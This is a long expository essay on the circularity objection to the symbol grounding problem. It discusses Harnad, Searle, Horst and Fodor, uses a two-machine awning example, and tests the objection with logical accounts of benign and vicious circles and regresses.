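# The circularity objection to symbol grounding

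## The objection and a two-machine example

The symbol grounding problem is how the symbols in a system, such as a computer or a brain, can have meaning for that system and not only for the people who read them. A symbol is a mark or physical state whose shape has no natural link to what it stands for. The word "horse", for example, neither looks nor sounds like a horse. Symbols therefore seem to need an interpretation, which assigns meanings to them, and a common hope is that the system's own behaviour can determine that interpretation. The circularity objection is that behaviour cannot do this, because it counts as the use of meaningful symbols only once the symbols have an interpretation. Yet natural languages seem to have the same structure. English speakers use "horse" for horses because the word means that, and the word means that because they use it that way, but nobody concludes that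 English is meaningless. The dispute is over whether this mutual dependence is a logical fault or a harmless feature of any convention.

"Interpretation" can also name the act of assigning meanings. Below it means the assignment itself, and an interpreter is whoever makes one.

### Harnad's statement of the problem

The psychologist Stevan Harnad gave the problem its classic form in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). He was challenging the theory that thinking is the manipulation of symbols by rule, as in a computer. He defined a symbol system by eight properties. It has physical tokens of arbitrary shape, such as scratches on paper or events in a computer, and explicit rules for manipulating them. The rules are themselves tokens and strings of tokens. The manipulation of tokens depends only on their shape and consists of combining and recombining them. Some tokens are atomic and others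 are strings. Finally, the whole system must be systematically interpretable, so that all its parts make sense together.

That last property requires only that somebody could assign meanings that fit. It does not put those meanings into the system, and Harnad objects that nothing else in the definition does either. The marks in a book can be interpreted, but their meaning comes from the readers' heads. Such meaning is called derived, while the meaning a symbol has for the system using it is called intrinsic. Harnad assumes that the meanings in people's heads are intrinsic, so a theory that accounts only for derived meaning leaves out what it was supposed to explain.

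He took one of his two illustrations from the philosopher John Searle. *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) introduced the Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese receives Chinese characters and follows English instructions for handing back others, going only by their shapes. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he understands none of them. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding. Critics answer that the man is only one part of the room, and that the room as a whole might understand Chinese even if he does not. The grounding problem doesn't depend on who is right, because it requires only that someone can correctly manipulate symbols that mean nothing to him.

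The other illustration is Harnad's own. Someone tries to learn Chinese as a second language from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese, so looking up a word leads only to more unknown characters. Harnad thinks this is difficult but possible, because cryptologists do something similar with lost languages by drawing on a first language and knowledge of the world. He thinks it would be impossible to learn Chinese as a *first* language from the same dictionary, and this second case matches the position of a purely symbolic model of the mind. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) summarizes the difficulty: "Take out the interpreter, and no meaning is to be found."

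Harnad proposed grounding symbols in the senses. A system would form icons, internal analogues of the patterns that objects cast on its sensory surfaces, and filter them down to the features that reliably separate one category from another. The names of these categories would be the elementary symbols, and other symbols could inherit their grounding. For example, someone who can pick out horses and stripes, and who learns that a zebra is a striped horse, could recognise a zebra at first sight. Harnad also proposed a behavioural test. If the system can discriminate, identify and describe the things its symbols are supposed to refer to, then its behaviour fixes their interpretation without the need for a reader. Searle had already rejected a simpler version of the idea. He imagined the man from the room inside a robot, where some of the characters come from a camera and others drive the legs.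 The man still only shuffles characters, and does not know that the camera or legs exist.

Some researchers reject the demand for intrinsic meaning. *Symbolic Behaviour in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) follows the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who held that a symbol, unlike a likeness or a physical trace, depends on an agreed link to what it stands for. On this view, a mark is a symbol only to some interpreter, so it is a mistake to look for meaning in the mark itself. This answers Harnad's complaint about the book but not his main concern, which was how the interpreter's own states come to be about anything.

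### Two machines and an awning

A small example shows what arbitrariness means in practice. A shop has an awning that should be open in rain and folded in sun. Machine 1, on the roof, detects the weather and sends a letter down a wire, A for rain or B for sun. Machine 2, at the other end, opens the awning when it receives A and folds it when it receives B.

If an engineer swaps the letters in both machines, so that Machine 1 sends B in rain and Machine 2 opens the awning on B, the awning works as before. If she swaps them in only one machine, the awning closes when it rains and opens when the sun comes out.

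| Machine 1 sends | Machine 2 responds | In rain | In sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| A for rain, B for sun | opens on A, folds on B | opens | folds |
| B for rain, A for sun | opens on B, folds on A | opens | folds |
| B for rain, A for sun | opens on A, folds on B | folds | opens |
| A for rain, B for sun | opens on B, folds on A | folds | opens |

Swapping A and B in both machines leaves the awning's movements unchanged because the two swaps cancel. Let *s* be the rule that takes weather to letters and *r* the rule that takes letters to movements, so that in weather *w* the awning does *r*(*s*(*w*)). Let *p* be the operation that swaps A and B. Swapping in both machines gives *r*(*p*(*p*(*s*(*w*)))), which equals *r*(*s*(*w*)). Swapping in only one machine gives *r*(*p*(*s*(*w*))), and every movement is wrong. The same holds for larger codes. With *n* kinds of weather, *n* letters and a different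 movement for each kind of weather, there are *n*! ways to give each kind of weather its own letter, and for each of them exactly one rule in Machine 2 gets every movement right. Five kinds of weather therefore allow 120 equally good codes.

The shape of the letter is therefore arbitrary, but the pair must use the same assignment when producing a symbol and when acting on it. Rain causes Machine 1 to send A, so each A has a causal tie to the weather, but B would have served as well. Harnad (1994), in *Computation Is Just Interpretable Symbol Manipulation*, makes the corresponding point about computers. Replacing all the symbol shapes in a computation leaves the computation the same, provided the same rules govern the new shapes. He notes that the words of natural languages are arbitrary in this way too.

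The awning pair is not a symbol system under Harnad's eight-part definition, because its rules are wiring rather than strings of tokens and its letters never combine into anything longer. It resembles his thermostat, which an observer can describe as following a rule about 70 degrees although the thermostat contains no such rule. The pair therefore cannot settle whether machines have intrinsic meaning. It is useful because it separates the choice of a symbol from the consistency of its use, which is hard to do in a full language.

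Taddeo and Floridi's *A Praxical Solution of the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2007) describes an agent with a comparable division of labour. One machine moves around a laboratory with light sensors and enters one internal state in dark places and another in light ones. The other machine gives each new state an unused symbol from a stock, stores the pair, and produces the same symbol whenever the state recurs. Taddeo and Floridi call the choice of symbol "arbitrary but not random", because similar agents would match similar symbols to similar states. But the agent is consistent only in the sense that it gives a recurring state the same symbol as before. Nothing in this basic design acts on the symbol, so there is no counterpart to the awning that folds in the rain.

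### The objection, step by step

One might say that A means rain because Machine 2 opens the awning when it receives A, and opening the awning is the right response to rain. But we would then need to explain why the movement is a response to news of rain, and not just a motor turning after a pulse. If we answer that A means rain, we assume the meaning we were trying to explain.

1. The shape of a symbol has no natural link to what the symbol stands for.
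2. A symbol therefore has a meaning only under an interpretation.
3. If a system's symbols are grounded, no outside reader supplies that interpretation.
4. Without an outside reader, only the system's behaviour could fix the interpretation: when it produces each symbol, and what it does on receiving one.
5. Behaviour counts as the correct or incorrect use of symbols only under an interpretation.
6. So the interpretation depends on the behaviour, and the behaviour is meaningful only given the interpretation.
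7. Therefore the account explains neither.

The philosopher Steven Horst has made a version of this argument against computational theories of mind. As stated, the argument has two weaknesses. First, premise 4 is about behaviour that an engineer could record as pulses and motor movements, without mentioning meaning, while premise 5 is about behaviour described in terms such as "responding correctly". There is a circle only if the fixing in premise 4 needs behaviour of the second sort. Second, step 7 follows from step 6 only if this kind of mutual dependence is vicious, meaning that it defeats the explanation, and logicians have tests for whether it is.

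People who raise the objection also tend to treat three complaints as one: that the explanation is circular, that it never ends, and that it doesn't determine meaning.

The circularity objection is that an account of how symbols get meaning already relies on meaning. Müller (2009), in *Symbol Grounding in Computational Systems*, presents it as a dilemma for the view that the mind is a digital computer. If the computer works on symbols that already have meaning, the theory has presupposed meaning. If it works on meaningless symbols, it lacks the intentions, interests and attention that Müller thinks grounding requires. Taddeo and Floridi (2005), in *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem*, raise the same objection to Harnad's proposal. They allow a system any computational or perceptual equipment but no semantic resources at the start, whether built in or supplied from outside. They ask where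 a category such as "quadruped animal" comes from. A neural network that learns from corrected examples gets the category from whoever chose and corrected them. One that learns without correction still needs built-in biases, and somebody has to check that the groupings it finds make sense. The point about corrected examples is hard to evade, but the one about biases is weaker, because a bias towards certain shapes may be no more meaningful than a sunflower's response to light.

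A regress is a different problem. Suppose someone tries to settle what A means by adding a panel to Machine 2 that lights up the word RAIN whenever A arrives. The word on the panel is another arbitrary shape that needs a reader, and if the reader understands it by means of inner symbols, those need a reader too. Each step adds a new interpreter, without end. The literature often uses "regress" for circles as well. Harnad described the dictionary search as a merry-go-round in 1990 and as an infinite regress in 1994, and *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) also uses "infinite regress". But a dictionary contains finitely many words, so if it defines every word it uses, any trail through it must eventually return to a word already passed, which strictly speaking makes it a circle.

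The remedy for the dictionary is the same under either name. If the learner gets enough of the defining words some other way, the rest can follow. *A Unified Formal Theory on the Logical Limits of Symbol Grounding* (2025) includes a theorem that no symbol is groundable without such a starting stock. The theorem follows directly from the definition of a "groundable" symbol as one whose chain of definitions reaches a member of the stock, since an empty stock has no members. It states Harnad's demand precisely but gives no independent reason to accept it. The definition is also permissive, because a single grounded word anywhere in the chain is enough. For example, "zebra" would be "groundable" for a learner who knew stripes but had never met a horse.

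A symbol's meaning is indeterminate when too many interpretations fit, and this can happen without a circle or an endless series. The awning pair works equally well if A means "it is raining", if it means "the sensor is wet", which would also cover a neighbour with a garden hose, or if it is an order to open the awning rather than a report. Relabelling changes which meaning goes with which symbol but leaves the physical system as it is, unlike the engineer's swap, which altered the machines. Harnad's 1994 paper gives an example with two symbols, one meaning that life is like a bagel and the other that it is not. Their meanings can be exchanged and everything still makes sense. Harnad conjectures that such exchanges would fail in arithmetic or English, apart from a few special cases, because changing one word's meaning would force changes throughout. The awning pair has only two letters, so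 their meanings are easier to exchange.

The complaints can also depend on one another. Müller argues that any use of the word "gold" is causally connected to many things, including jewellers' shops and chemistry textbooks, and that only a speaker's intention to refer to the metal picks out the right one. He concludes that grounding requires intentions. This is an argument from indeterminacy. If something other than an intention could narrow down the candidates, the second half of his dilemma would lose its support, and so would his charge of circularity.

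### An agreed convention

In May 1996 a student posted a short account of the symbol grounding problem to an online discussion at the University of Southampton, where Harnad taught. She wrote that symbols take on only the meanings people give them, and that "these meanings must follow an agreed convention", since a symbol is no good if it represents different things to different people. Harnad (1996) disagreed in *Re: Symbol Grounding Problem*. He replied that a system that depends on the mediation of users "is still ungrounded". To be grounded, it must itself be able to pick out what its symbols are about. He also didn't think disagreement between people was the difficulty. A grounded system's symbols might be ambiguous, and might not mean what they mean to anyone else, but they would at least mean something.

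Harnad's reply is right about one half of the student's remark. If a symbol has meaning only because people gave it one, its meaning is derived, even if everybody agrees on it. But he should have given the other half more attention. He took agreement to be between the people who use a system. In the awning pair, the relevant agreement is between two parts of the system, and it holds whether or not anybody is thinking about the letter A. Some consistency is necessary, because if Machine 1 picked its letter at random each time, the letter would carry no information about the weather. Since Harnad also allows for ambiguity in a grounded system, he needs to explain how much consistency a symbol must have to mean anything.

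Still, somebody built the two machines, and if the engineer miswires Machine 2, the awning will keep folding in the rain for years because neither machine contains anything that detects a mistake. The shopkeeper notices when her customers get wet. Müller (2015), in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, raises this difficulty about robots that the AI researcher Luc Steels offered as a solution to the grounding problem. The robots achieve communicative success, but Müller asks, "'success' to whom?" He answers that the programmers supply the standard from outside.

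The philosopher David Lewis argued that a convention doesn't need a founding agreement. But it still seems to need something that follows it and to which breaking it matters. If that must be an interpreter, the regress starts again, so the question is whether anything else could keep a convention.

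## Logical analysis: when a circle or a regress is a defect

The numbered objection ends by inferring that if interpretation and behaviour depend on each other, the account explains neither. That inference needs an argument, because mutual dependence is often harmless. Two playing cards can hold each other up. Whether a circle is vicious depends on what kind of dependence it involves and on what the account was supposed to achieve. (An interpretation is still an assignment of meanings here, not the act of making one.)

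### Circles in definition, justification, explanation and time

A dictionary that defines "shy" as "timid" and "timid" as "shy" contains a circle of definition. Both entries are accurate, but they don't help a reader who knows neither word. Two strangers who vouch for each other's honesty form a circle of justification if nobody else vouches for either. If Ann went to the party only because Ben went, and Ben went only because Ann did, the explanation is circular, since it doesn't tell us why they didn't both stay at home.

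A causal loop over time is different because each state comes from an earlier one, and no state helps to cause itself. For example, a heater switches on when a room is cold, warms the room, and switches off once the room is warm. The temperature and the heater depend on each other, but always on an earlier state. The word "horse" works partly like this. A child uses it for horses because she heard adults do so, and younger children will copy her. Usage and meaning don't form a circle here, because each depends on the other at an earlier time. But this history needs a beginning, and how the first conventions began is a separate problem.

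An objector can reply that the question is what makes it true *now* that "horse" means horses. Philosophers of science have a similar dispute. Humeans think a law of nature is only a summary of particular events, so the events explain the law. But scientists also explain events by citing laws, and critics call the combination circular. Kovacs (2021), in *There Is No Distinctively Semantic Circularity Objection to Humean Laws*, describes a common reply. The events explain the law by being what it consists of, the law explains the events scientifically, and the two kinds of explanation don't combine into a loop. "Because" may be ambiguous in the same way when we talk about words. People say "horse" because it means horses, which is about their reasons. It means horses because people use it that way, which is about what meaning consists in. This reply depends on the claim that the two kinds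 of explanation don't combine, which critics of Humeanism deny.

Kovacs also gives an example that resembles a community of speakers. A school of fish swims towards food, which is nothing more than each fish swimming towards it, yet it seems right that one particular fish swims that way because the school does. Kovacs counts an explanation as circular only if something explains itself or two things explain each other. The school's movement is a different fact from one fish's movement, so there is no circle unless each fish's movement also explains the school's. Many philosophers would accept that it does, and Kovacs admits that his example won't convince everyone. The example may also seem plausible partly because of timing, since a real fish follows what its neighbours did a moment ago.

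Some circles are genuine but acceptable. One theory explains the meaning of a sentence by the conditions under which it is true. Another holds that there is no more to truth than the equivalence between "it is true that snow is white" and "snow is white". Critics say that holding both theories is circular. Horisk, in *Truth, Meaning, and Circularity*, finds a circle in the explanation of the two concepts but thinks it is acceptable. She finds none in the order in which someone comes to know a sentence's meaning and its truth condition.

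Whether such a circle is acceptable depends on what we want from the explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* compares explanations of this sort to an exchange rate. If a dollar is worth 0.7 pounds, a pound is worth about 1.43 dollars. We learn what each currency is worth relative to the other, but not what gives either of them its value. Symbol grounding is a question about where meaning comes from, so two concepts that clarify each other would not answer it.

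The same entry distinguishes circular explanations from holistic ones, which explain a feature of a collection's members by what the whole collection is like. For example, some philosophers think a belief is justified because it belongs to a coherent system, not because another single belief supports it. The awning pair can be explained in this way. The two machines' rules match, which is a fact about the pair that the engineer can check from the wiring, and neither rule makes the other correct.

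### When a circular definition is still usable

Some definitions only look circular. Mathematicians can define powers by stipulating that *m*⁰ is 1 and that *m*ⁿ⁺¹ is *m*ⁿ times *m*. The definition uses powers to define powers, but each step refers to a smaller exponent, so 2³ leads to 2², then to 2¹, and stops at 2⁰. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) explains that there is an equivalent noncircular definition in arithmetic.

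Other definitions can't be stated without the term they define. The philosopher Lloyd Humberstone distinguished two faults that such a definition might have. A definition is analytically circular if it uses a concept in stating when that concept applies. It is inferentially circular if every argument from the stated conditions to the conclusion that the concept applies is circular, so that nobody could use the definition to find out whether it does. A definition can be analytically circular without being inferentially circular.

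Burgess (2008), in *When is circularity in definitions benign?*, turned this into a two-part test. We must be able to confirm the stated condition without first confirming that the concept applies, and to refute the condition without first refuting that the concept applies. Suppose someone defines a cow as anything that Charles knows to be a cow. We can refute the condition by showing that Charles has no such belief. But we can't confirm it without checking the animal, because Charles can't know that something is a cow unless it is one. If we change "knows" to "believes", the definition passes both parts, since we need only ask Charles. It is still a bad definition, but only because Charles might be wrong about cows. Burgess uses the same test to defend a more serious definition, which says that red things are those that look red to suitable observers in normal conditions. We can find out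 how a thing looks to people before we settle what colour it is. He does not require that the definition could teach "red" to a beginner.

Suppose A means rain if Machine 2 responds to it correctly. This definition fails Burgess's test, because the engineer can't tell whether opening the awning is correct until she knows what A means. Now suppose "horse" means horses if English speakers take it to mean horses. This definition passes, because a linguist can ask the speakers, but only because they already have beliefs about horses and meanings, which is what an account of grounding has to explain. Burgess's test is about whether somebody can apply a definition, so it is too lenient for an account that must explain how anybody came to be able to apply one.

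### Running a circular definition

The logicians Anil Gupta and Nuel Belnap took a more radical view. In their revision theory, a circular definition is legitimate as it stands and supplies a rule for improving guesses about what the defined term applies to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with an invented predicate, G. Something is G if it is Socrates, or if it is Plato and is G, or if it is Aristotle and is not G.

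To apply the definition, we guess which things are G, use the guess wherever "is G" occurs in the definition, and work out which things satisfy it. If we guess that everything is G, Socrates qualifies by name, Plato qualifies because we guessed that he was G, and Aristotle fails because we guessed that he was G. Everything else fails because the definition doesn't name it. We then use the result as the next guess.

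| Round | Guessing that everything is G | Guessing that only Xenocrates is G |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Socrates, Plato | Socrates, Aristotle |
| 2 | Socrates, Plato, Aristotle | Socrates |
| 3 | Socrates, Plato | Socrates, Aristotle |

Socrates is always in and Xenocrates is always out, whatever the starting guess. Aristotle alternates between in and out forever, like the truth value of the liar sentence, "This sentence is not true". Plato stays wherever the starting guess put him, like the truth value of "This sentence is true", which we can consistently call true or false.

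Other circular definitions settle every case. Suppose 0 is G if either 0 or 1 is G, 1 is G if neither of them is, and nothing else is ever G. If we guess that nothing is G, the first round gives the result that only 1 is G. The second gives the result that only 0 is G, and further rounds don't change this. Every other guess also reaches this result within two rounds.

In the revision theory, no circular definition lets us prove anything new in the vocabulary we had before we introduced the term. This limits the harm done by even a definition as bad as "something is G if it is not G", which may fail to settle what is G. According to the encyclopedia, a predicate can have meaning without a definite list of things it applies to, because otherwise "bald" would be meaningless.

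### One solution, many or none

The same three outcomes appear in school algebra, where each of two unknowns can depend on the other. Take

x = y/2 + 1 and y = x/2 + 1.

Substituting the second equation into the first gives x = x/4 + 3/2, so x is 2, and then y is 2 as well. We can also start by guessing 10 for both and apply the equations repeatedly. This gives 6 for both, then 4, 3 and 2.5, halving the distance to 2 each time. The equations therefore determine both numbers, even though they define each in terms of the other.

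The equations x = y and y = x have infinitely many solutions because they are equivalent. Substituting y = x + 1 into x = y + 1 gives x = x + 2, so those two equations have no solution.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Revision Theory of Truth* gives a parallel example using sentences. The liar sentence can't consistently be true or false, while "This sentence is true" can consistently be either. But there is exactly one way to consistently assign truth values to these three sentences: P is "Q is true or R is true", Q is "P is true", and R is "P is not true". One of Q and R must be true, so P is true, which makes Q true and R false. A unique solution is strong evidence that a circle is benign, but logicians don't all take it as proof. On most versions of the main rival approach, which goes back to Saul Kripke, all three sentences are neither true nor false.

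Statisticians use circles of this kind to sort data into groups. Suppose we want to divide the numbers 1, 2, 9 and 10 into two groups, so that each number belongs to the group whose average is nearer. We need the averages to assign the numbers, but we can't calculate the averages until the numbers are assigned. We can start with a poor guess, say averages of 1 and 2. Then 1 forms a group alone, and 2, 9 and 10 form the other, with an average of 7. Now 2 is nearer to 1 than to 7, so it changes groups. The averages become 1.5 and 9.5, and no number changes groups after that.

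The method works because the four numbers come from outside the circle. Such numbers may not determine a single answer. For example, if the numbers are 1, 2 and 3, the method can put 2 in either group, depending on the starting guess. The numbers also don't determine which group we call A and which B.

A convention is like this too. Let x be the letter that Machine 1 sends in rain and y the letter on which Machine 2 opens the awning. The awning works if x = y, so there are two solutions, A for both and B for both, which is what we mean by calling the convention arbitrary. Having two solutions would be a defect if we expected the equation alone to determine which letter the machines use. But the engineer has wired Machine 1 to send A, so Machine 2 has to open on A. The convention resembles Plato in the revision process, who could be in or out but stays where he starts.

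Having a solution doesn't guarantee reaching it. Suppose Machine 1 sends A in rain, Machine 2 opens on B, and each can switch to the letter the other is using. If only one switches, they match. If both switch at once, they are still mismatched, and this can repeat forever. Some situations have no solution at all. If a spy wants to send whichever letter the enemy doesn't expect, and the enemy wants to expect whichever letter the spy sends, any settled code would give one of them a reason to change.

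So mutual dependence doesn't by itself make a convention logically defective. But the unknowns in this example are letters, and from x = y we learn only that the two machines use them consistently. An objector can accept this and still ask why using a letter consistently should make it mean something.

### Which regresses are vicious

If snow is white, then it is true that snow is white, and it is true that it is true that snow is white, and so on without end. Maurin (2007), in *Infinite Regress*, notes that most people find this series harmless. Each claim follows from the one before, and the colour of snow doesn't depend on any of them. A regress is a defect, however, in an office where a signature is valid only once a more senior official has validly countersigned it. If there is no most senior official, no signature is ever valid, because each one depends on a later one.

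Maurin examines several accounts of what makes a regress vicious and keeps only the one based on dependence. On this account, a regress is vicious because of how the series arises, and in particular whether earlier members depend on later ones. If a theory contradicts itself, or needs infinitely many things where we know there are finitely many, the regress is only a symptom of a problem the theory already had. The impossibility of infinity can't be what makes a regress vicious either, since the harmless regresses would then be vicious too.

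Even then, philosophers disagree about what goes wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case in which Anne borrows a bag of sugar from Breanna, who borrowed it from Craig, who borrowed it from Devi, and so on without end. We can say where each person got the sugar, but nobody is a bag short, so the sugar seems to have come from nowhere. The philosopher Ricki Bliss replies that such a regress does explain how each member came to have what it has, and fails only to explain why there is any to be had. Derived meaning is borrowed in much the same way. A chain of readers might explain how each symbol got its meaning from the next, but Harnad asked how any symbol could have meaning without borrowing it, and for that question the chain is vicious.

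Graham Priest imagines an endless row of objects, each of which becomes active only if the next one makes it active. Either all of them are active or none are, and nothing in the row determines which. Only something outside the row could determine that, just as only something outside the equation x = y could determine the values of x and y.

An endless series can also be harmless if its members don't pass along the feature that needs explaining. Peter Klein argues that every justified belief needs a reason, which needs another reason, without end. He thinks this is no problem because one claim could be a reason for another by, say, making it more probable, whether or not the reason is itself justified. Similarly, whether the regress of interpreters is vicious depends on whether an interpreter's own states must already have meaning before it can give meaning to anything else. If they must,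 the regress is vicious. If it is enough for the interpreter to act in a certain way, the regress need not start. We can't determine by logic alone which is true.

### A theorem about self-grounding

*A Unified Formal Theory on the Logical Limits of Symbol Grounding* attempts to show by logic alone that purely symbolic systems cannot ground themselves. It defines a purely symbolic system as one that starts with no meaningful symbols. Its definition of "groundable" already rules out grounding in such a system, so the first step of the proof is enough to establish the negative result.

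The remaining steps use self-reference. If the system is strong enough for arithmetic, there is a sentence P that it can prove equivalent to "P is not groundable". If P is groundable, the system proves that P is false, which the paper counts as a contradiction. If P is not groundable, the system proves P, even though P is meaningless by the paper's definitions. The paper calls this a "rupture" between proof and meaning and concludes that the system can't consistently and completely determine which of its sentences are groundable.

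That conclusion doesn't follow. A system with an empty stock can correctly answer "not groundable" every time. P is then a provable truth about itself, like "This sentence has fewer than a hundred words". A contradiction would arise only if we added a rule that systems may prove only groundable sentences, and that rule would also stop a purely symbolic system from proving that 1 + 1 = 2. The liar sentence is paradoxical because any sentence and the claim that it is true have the same truth value. Groundability has no such link to truth. "Horses have six legs" is false, but its words are as groundable as those of any true sentence about horses.

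The next theorem has the same problem. It is meant to show that a system with a finite stock always has some provable sentence beyond that stock. The proof again uses a sentence equivalent to "This sentence is not groundable", and it rules out that the sentence is groundable because the system would then prove its negation. But a consistent system can prove the negation of a groundable sentence, as long as it doesn't also prove the sentence itself, so the self-referring sentence may be groundable and false. The paper's later claims, that no general rule of inference and no fixed algorithm could do all the grounding, depend largely on the self-referring sentence.

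The definitions also don't cover the awning example. The letter A has no definition in terms of other symbols, so it is "groundable" only if somebody puts it in the stock, regardless of how the weather and the wiring affect it. The theory therefore leaves open whether a convention between two parts of a system could ground a symbol.

### A checklist for circles

1. Does "because" mean the same thing in both halves of the circle? If not, someone needs to show that the two explanations link up.
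2. Does the circle disappear when we add dates? If each step depends on an earlier one, ask how the series began.
3. How many solutions are there? If there are none, the account is inconsistent. If there are several, look for a fact outside the circle that selects one.
4. Can we check either half without having already settled the other?
5. Is the account supposed to explain why this symbol has this meaning, or why any symbol has meaning at all?

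## Conceptual arguments: whether every symbol needs an interpreter

Since logic can't tell us whether an interpreter must already have meaningful states, philosophers have asked what it takes for anything to be a symbol with a meaning. (Interpretation here means the act of assigning a meaning. Computer scientists also have a narrower sense, which gets its own definition below.)

Horst (1996), in *Symbols, Computation, and Intentionality*, argued that symbols depend on minds. He was attacking the theory that the mind is a computer, particularly the philosopher Jerry Fodor's version of it. Fodor held that people think in an inner language, often called Mentalese. On his view, to believe that Lincoln was president is to have a Mentalese sentence in your head that means that Lincoln was president and that functions as a belief in your reasoning. The belief gets its meaning from the sentence,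 and Horst asked where the sentence gets its meaning.

### Four ways for a mark to have a meaning

Horst thinks "means" is ambiguous, and he illustrates this with a detective story. A rich lawyer, dying of poison, writes PAIN on a piece of paper. Inspector Lestrade takes it as a complaint. Sherlock Holmes discovers that the lawyer's heir is his French housekeeper, that she baked his bread, and that *pain* is French for bread.

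| The mark has a meaning because | What PAIN means | What this requires |
|---|---|---|
| its author intended one | bread, if Holmes is right | an author with an intention |
| somebody took it to have one | suffering to Lestrade, bread to Holmes | a reader |
| a convention gives it one | suffering in English, bread in French | people who share the convention |
| somebody could adopt a convention for it | anything at all | no actual author, reader or convention |

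The four ways do not always occur together. Lestrade and Holmes would have read the note just as they did if the lawyer had been scribbling random letters. The last way is very broad, since dark patterns on a canyon wall could be letters in some future alphabet, even if nobody ever invents it.

Suppose a Mentalese sentence means something in one of the first three ways. Then your belief about Lincoln depends on somebody's intention, somebody's reading or some people's shared understanding, and each of these is a matter of what goes on in minds. If Fodor's theory covers all minds, those mental states get their meaning from further Mentalese sentences. Either the series leads back to you, which makes the account circular, or it never ends. Both would be vicious by the test of dependence, because each mental state would have to borrow its meaning from another.

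The step from conventions to minds is the weakest. Horst thinks a convention, though not itself a mental state, can exist only if people share an understanding of how to use the symbols, but he offers little support for this beyond saying it is "surely" so. David Lewis also defined convention partly by what people believe and prefer, but whether a convention needs beliefs is a question for game theory.

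In a 1999 article, Horst compared the dependence of symbols on thoughts with Aristotle's remark about the word "healthy". Healthy food is food that helps to keep a body healthy, so the word applies to bodies first and to food second. Similarly, he argues, a symbol's meaning presupposes the meaning of thoughts. But the comparison suggests a reply. Vegetables count as healthy only because of what they do for bodies, yet eating them can help to explain why somebody is healthy. The explanation lies in their vitamins, which a chemist can describe without mentioning health. A symbol could therefore help to explain a thought if it had some property that we could describe without mentioning thoughts, which rules out intentions, readings and shared understandings.

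### The demons and the thinker's own reading

Horst first considers whether an outsider could be interpreting the symbols in people's heads. He imagines two worlds that no human could tell apart. In one, undetectable demons watch every brain as if it were a computer and assign a meaning to each of its symbols, while the other has no demons. If thoughts got their meaning from outside interpreters, people would have beliefs in the first world and none in the second. Horst thinks it is clear that they would have the same beliefs in both. Nor would anyone start believing something new if the demons reshuffled their assignments.

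In his preface to the 2011 edition, Horst writes that he now trusts intuitions about possibility much less than he used to, although he stands by his criticisms. The demon case can still be convincing if we trust such intuitions somewhat less, because we ascribe beliefs to one another every day without wondering about demons. But it rules out only outside readers as the source of meaning. The two worlds contain the same rain, horses and human past, so thoughts could still get their meaning from those.

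The other candidate for interpreter is the thinker. Horst points out that people have no experience of writing or reading symbols when they think. He also borrows an argument that Thomas Reid and Edmund Husserl directed mainly at David Hume, against the view that the mind reaches the world only through inner objects that stand for outer ones. Suppose you decide that a pin on a map will stand for Paris. You must already be able to think of Paris without using the pin, or you would only be deciding that the pin stands for whatever it stands for. You may know very little about the object, as when you know a number only as the limit of some series, but you must have some way of thinking of it. So a symbol that you have to interpret can't be what first lets you think of its object.

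This is a good argument against inner symbols whose owner assigns their meanings, but it doesn't apply to a symbol that became connected with something without anybody deciding that it should. For example, the letter A could move Machine 2's awning without the machine first having to think of rain.

### Interpretable in principle

The fourth way of having a meaning seems to avoid the circle because it requires no actual mind, only that some mapping exist from the symbol to its meaning. Such a mapping always exists, but so do mappings from the same symbol to everything else, including the number two and the Crimean War. If a mapping were enough to make a thought about something, every thought would be about everything. Nor does the existence of a mapping to Lincoln explain why Jones is thinking of Lincoln, since a mapping to Napoleon exists too.

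A defender of Fodor could say that a system of symbols allows fewer sensible interpretations than a single symbol does. Horst agrees, but he gives an example in which many interpretations remain. A computer takes the strings of digits in two storage locations and puts a third string in another. The machine adds if we read the strings as whole numbers, but it also adds if we read each string as twice that number, since doubling two numbers doubles their sum. The same is true of any other multiple, as long as we apply it to every string. Horst also argues that every formal system has an interpretation in arithmetic, so if a consistent interpretation were enough for meaning, all our thoughts would be about numbers.

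Horst also argues that the fourth way depends on minds more than it appears to. Before a shape can stand for Lincoln, it has to count as a symbol of some type, as a squiggle counts as the letter P, and he thinks such types exist only by convention. This may be true of letters, but it is harder to believe of symbols in computers, for a reason Horst himself gives.

### What survives of computational psychology

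Horst defines a "machine-counter" as one of several possible states of a component, where the component's state determines what it contributes to the working of the machine. By this definition, the two pulses that Machine 1 can send down its wire are machine-counters of different types. They differ in type because they have different effects on the awning, whether or not anyone agrees to treat them differently.

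Horst uses this idea to rebuild Fodor's theory without conventions. In this version, we can describe the mind by something like a table of states and transitions, and some of the states vary with what the person is thinking about. He calls the result "bowdlerized", after the cleaned-up editions of books in Victorian England. The theory describes the form of thinking but takes for granted that thoughts are about things.

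Horst thinks this may be enough for a science. Newton described exactly how bodies attract one another without explaining why they do. Chemists had the periodic table decades before they had a theory of subatomic particles. Similarly, the computer could give psychologists an exact mathematical description of thinking, and a way to connect it with neuroscience, without showing them what makes a thought meaningful. Horst insists only that failing to solve a philosophical problem would not make their research a failure; he doesn't predict that they will succeed.

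A computer with sensors might print "My, but it's dark in here!" whenever it detects that the lights have gone out. Horst also finds it plausible that causal links of this kind are part of what makes a thought be about something. He objects that a theory relying on them no longer explains meaning by symbols alone, so it is no longer the theory Fodor first proposed. That is a fair objection to Fodor, but anyone who wants to ground symbols can accept it, since Harnad's main idea was to add the senses. Horst even suggests that if there is an explanation of why thoughts mean anything, we should look for it in the relations between a whole organism and its environment.

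His argument that symbols can't explain how thoughts have meaning therefore depends on his four ways being the only ways a symbol can mean something. Several philosophers and computer scientists have tried to describe a fifth.

### Acting on a symbol without interpreting it

Ludwig Wittgenstein noted that a walker could take a signpost's pointing finger to mean "go the other way". A second sign explaining the first would also need a reader, just as the panel that lit up the word RAIN did. He concluded that there must be a way of grasping a rule without interpreting it. An ordinary walker simply turns left when the finger points left, because she has learned to and because people have a custom of using signposts this way.

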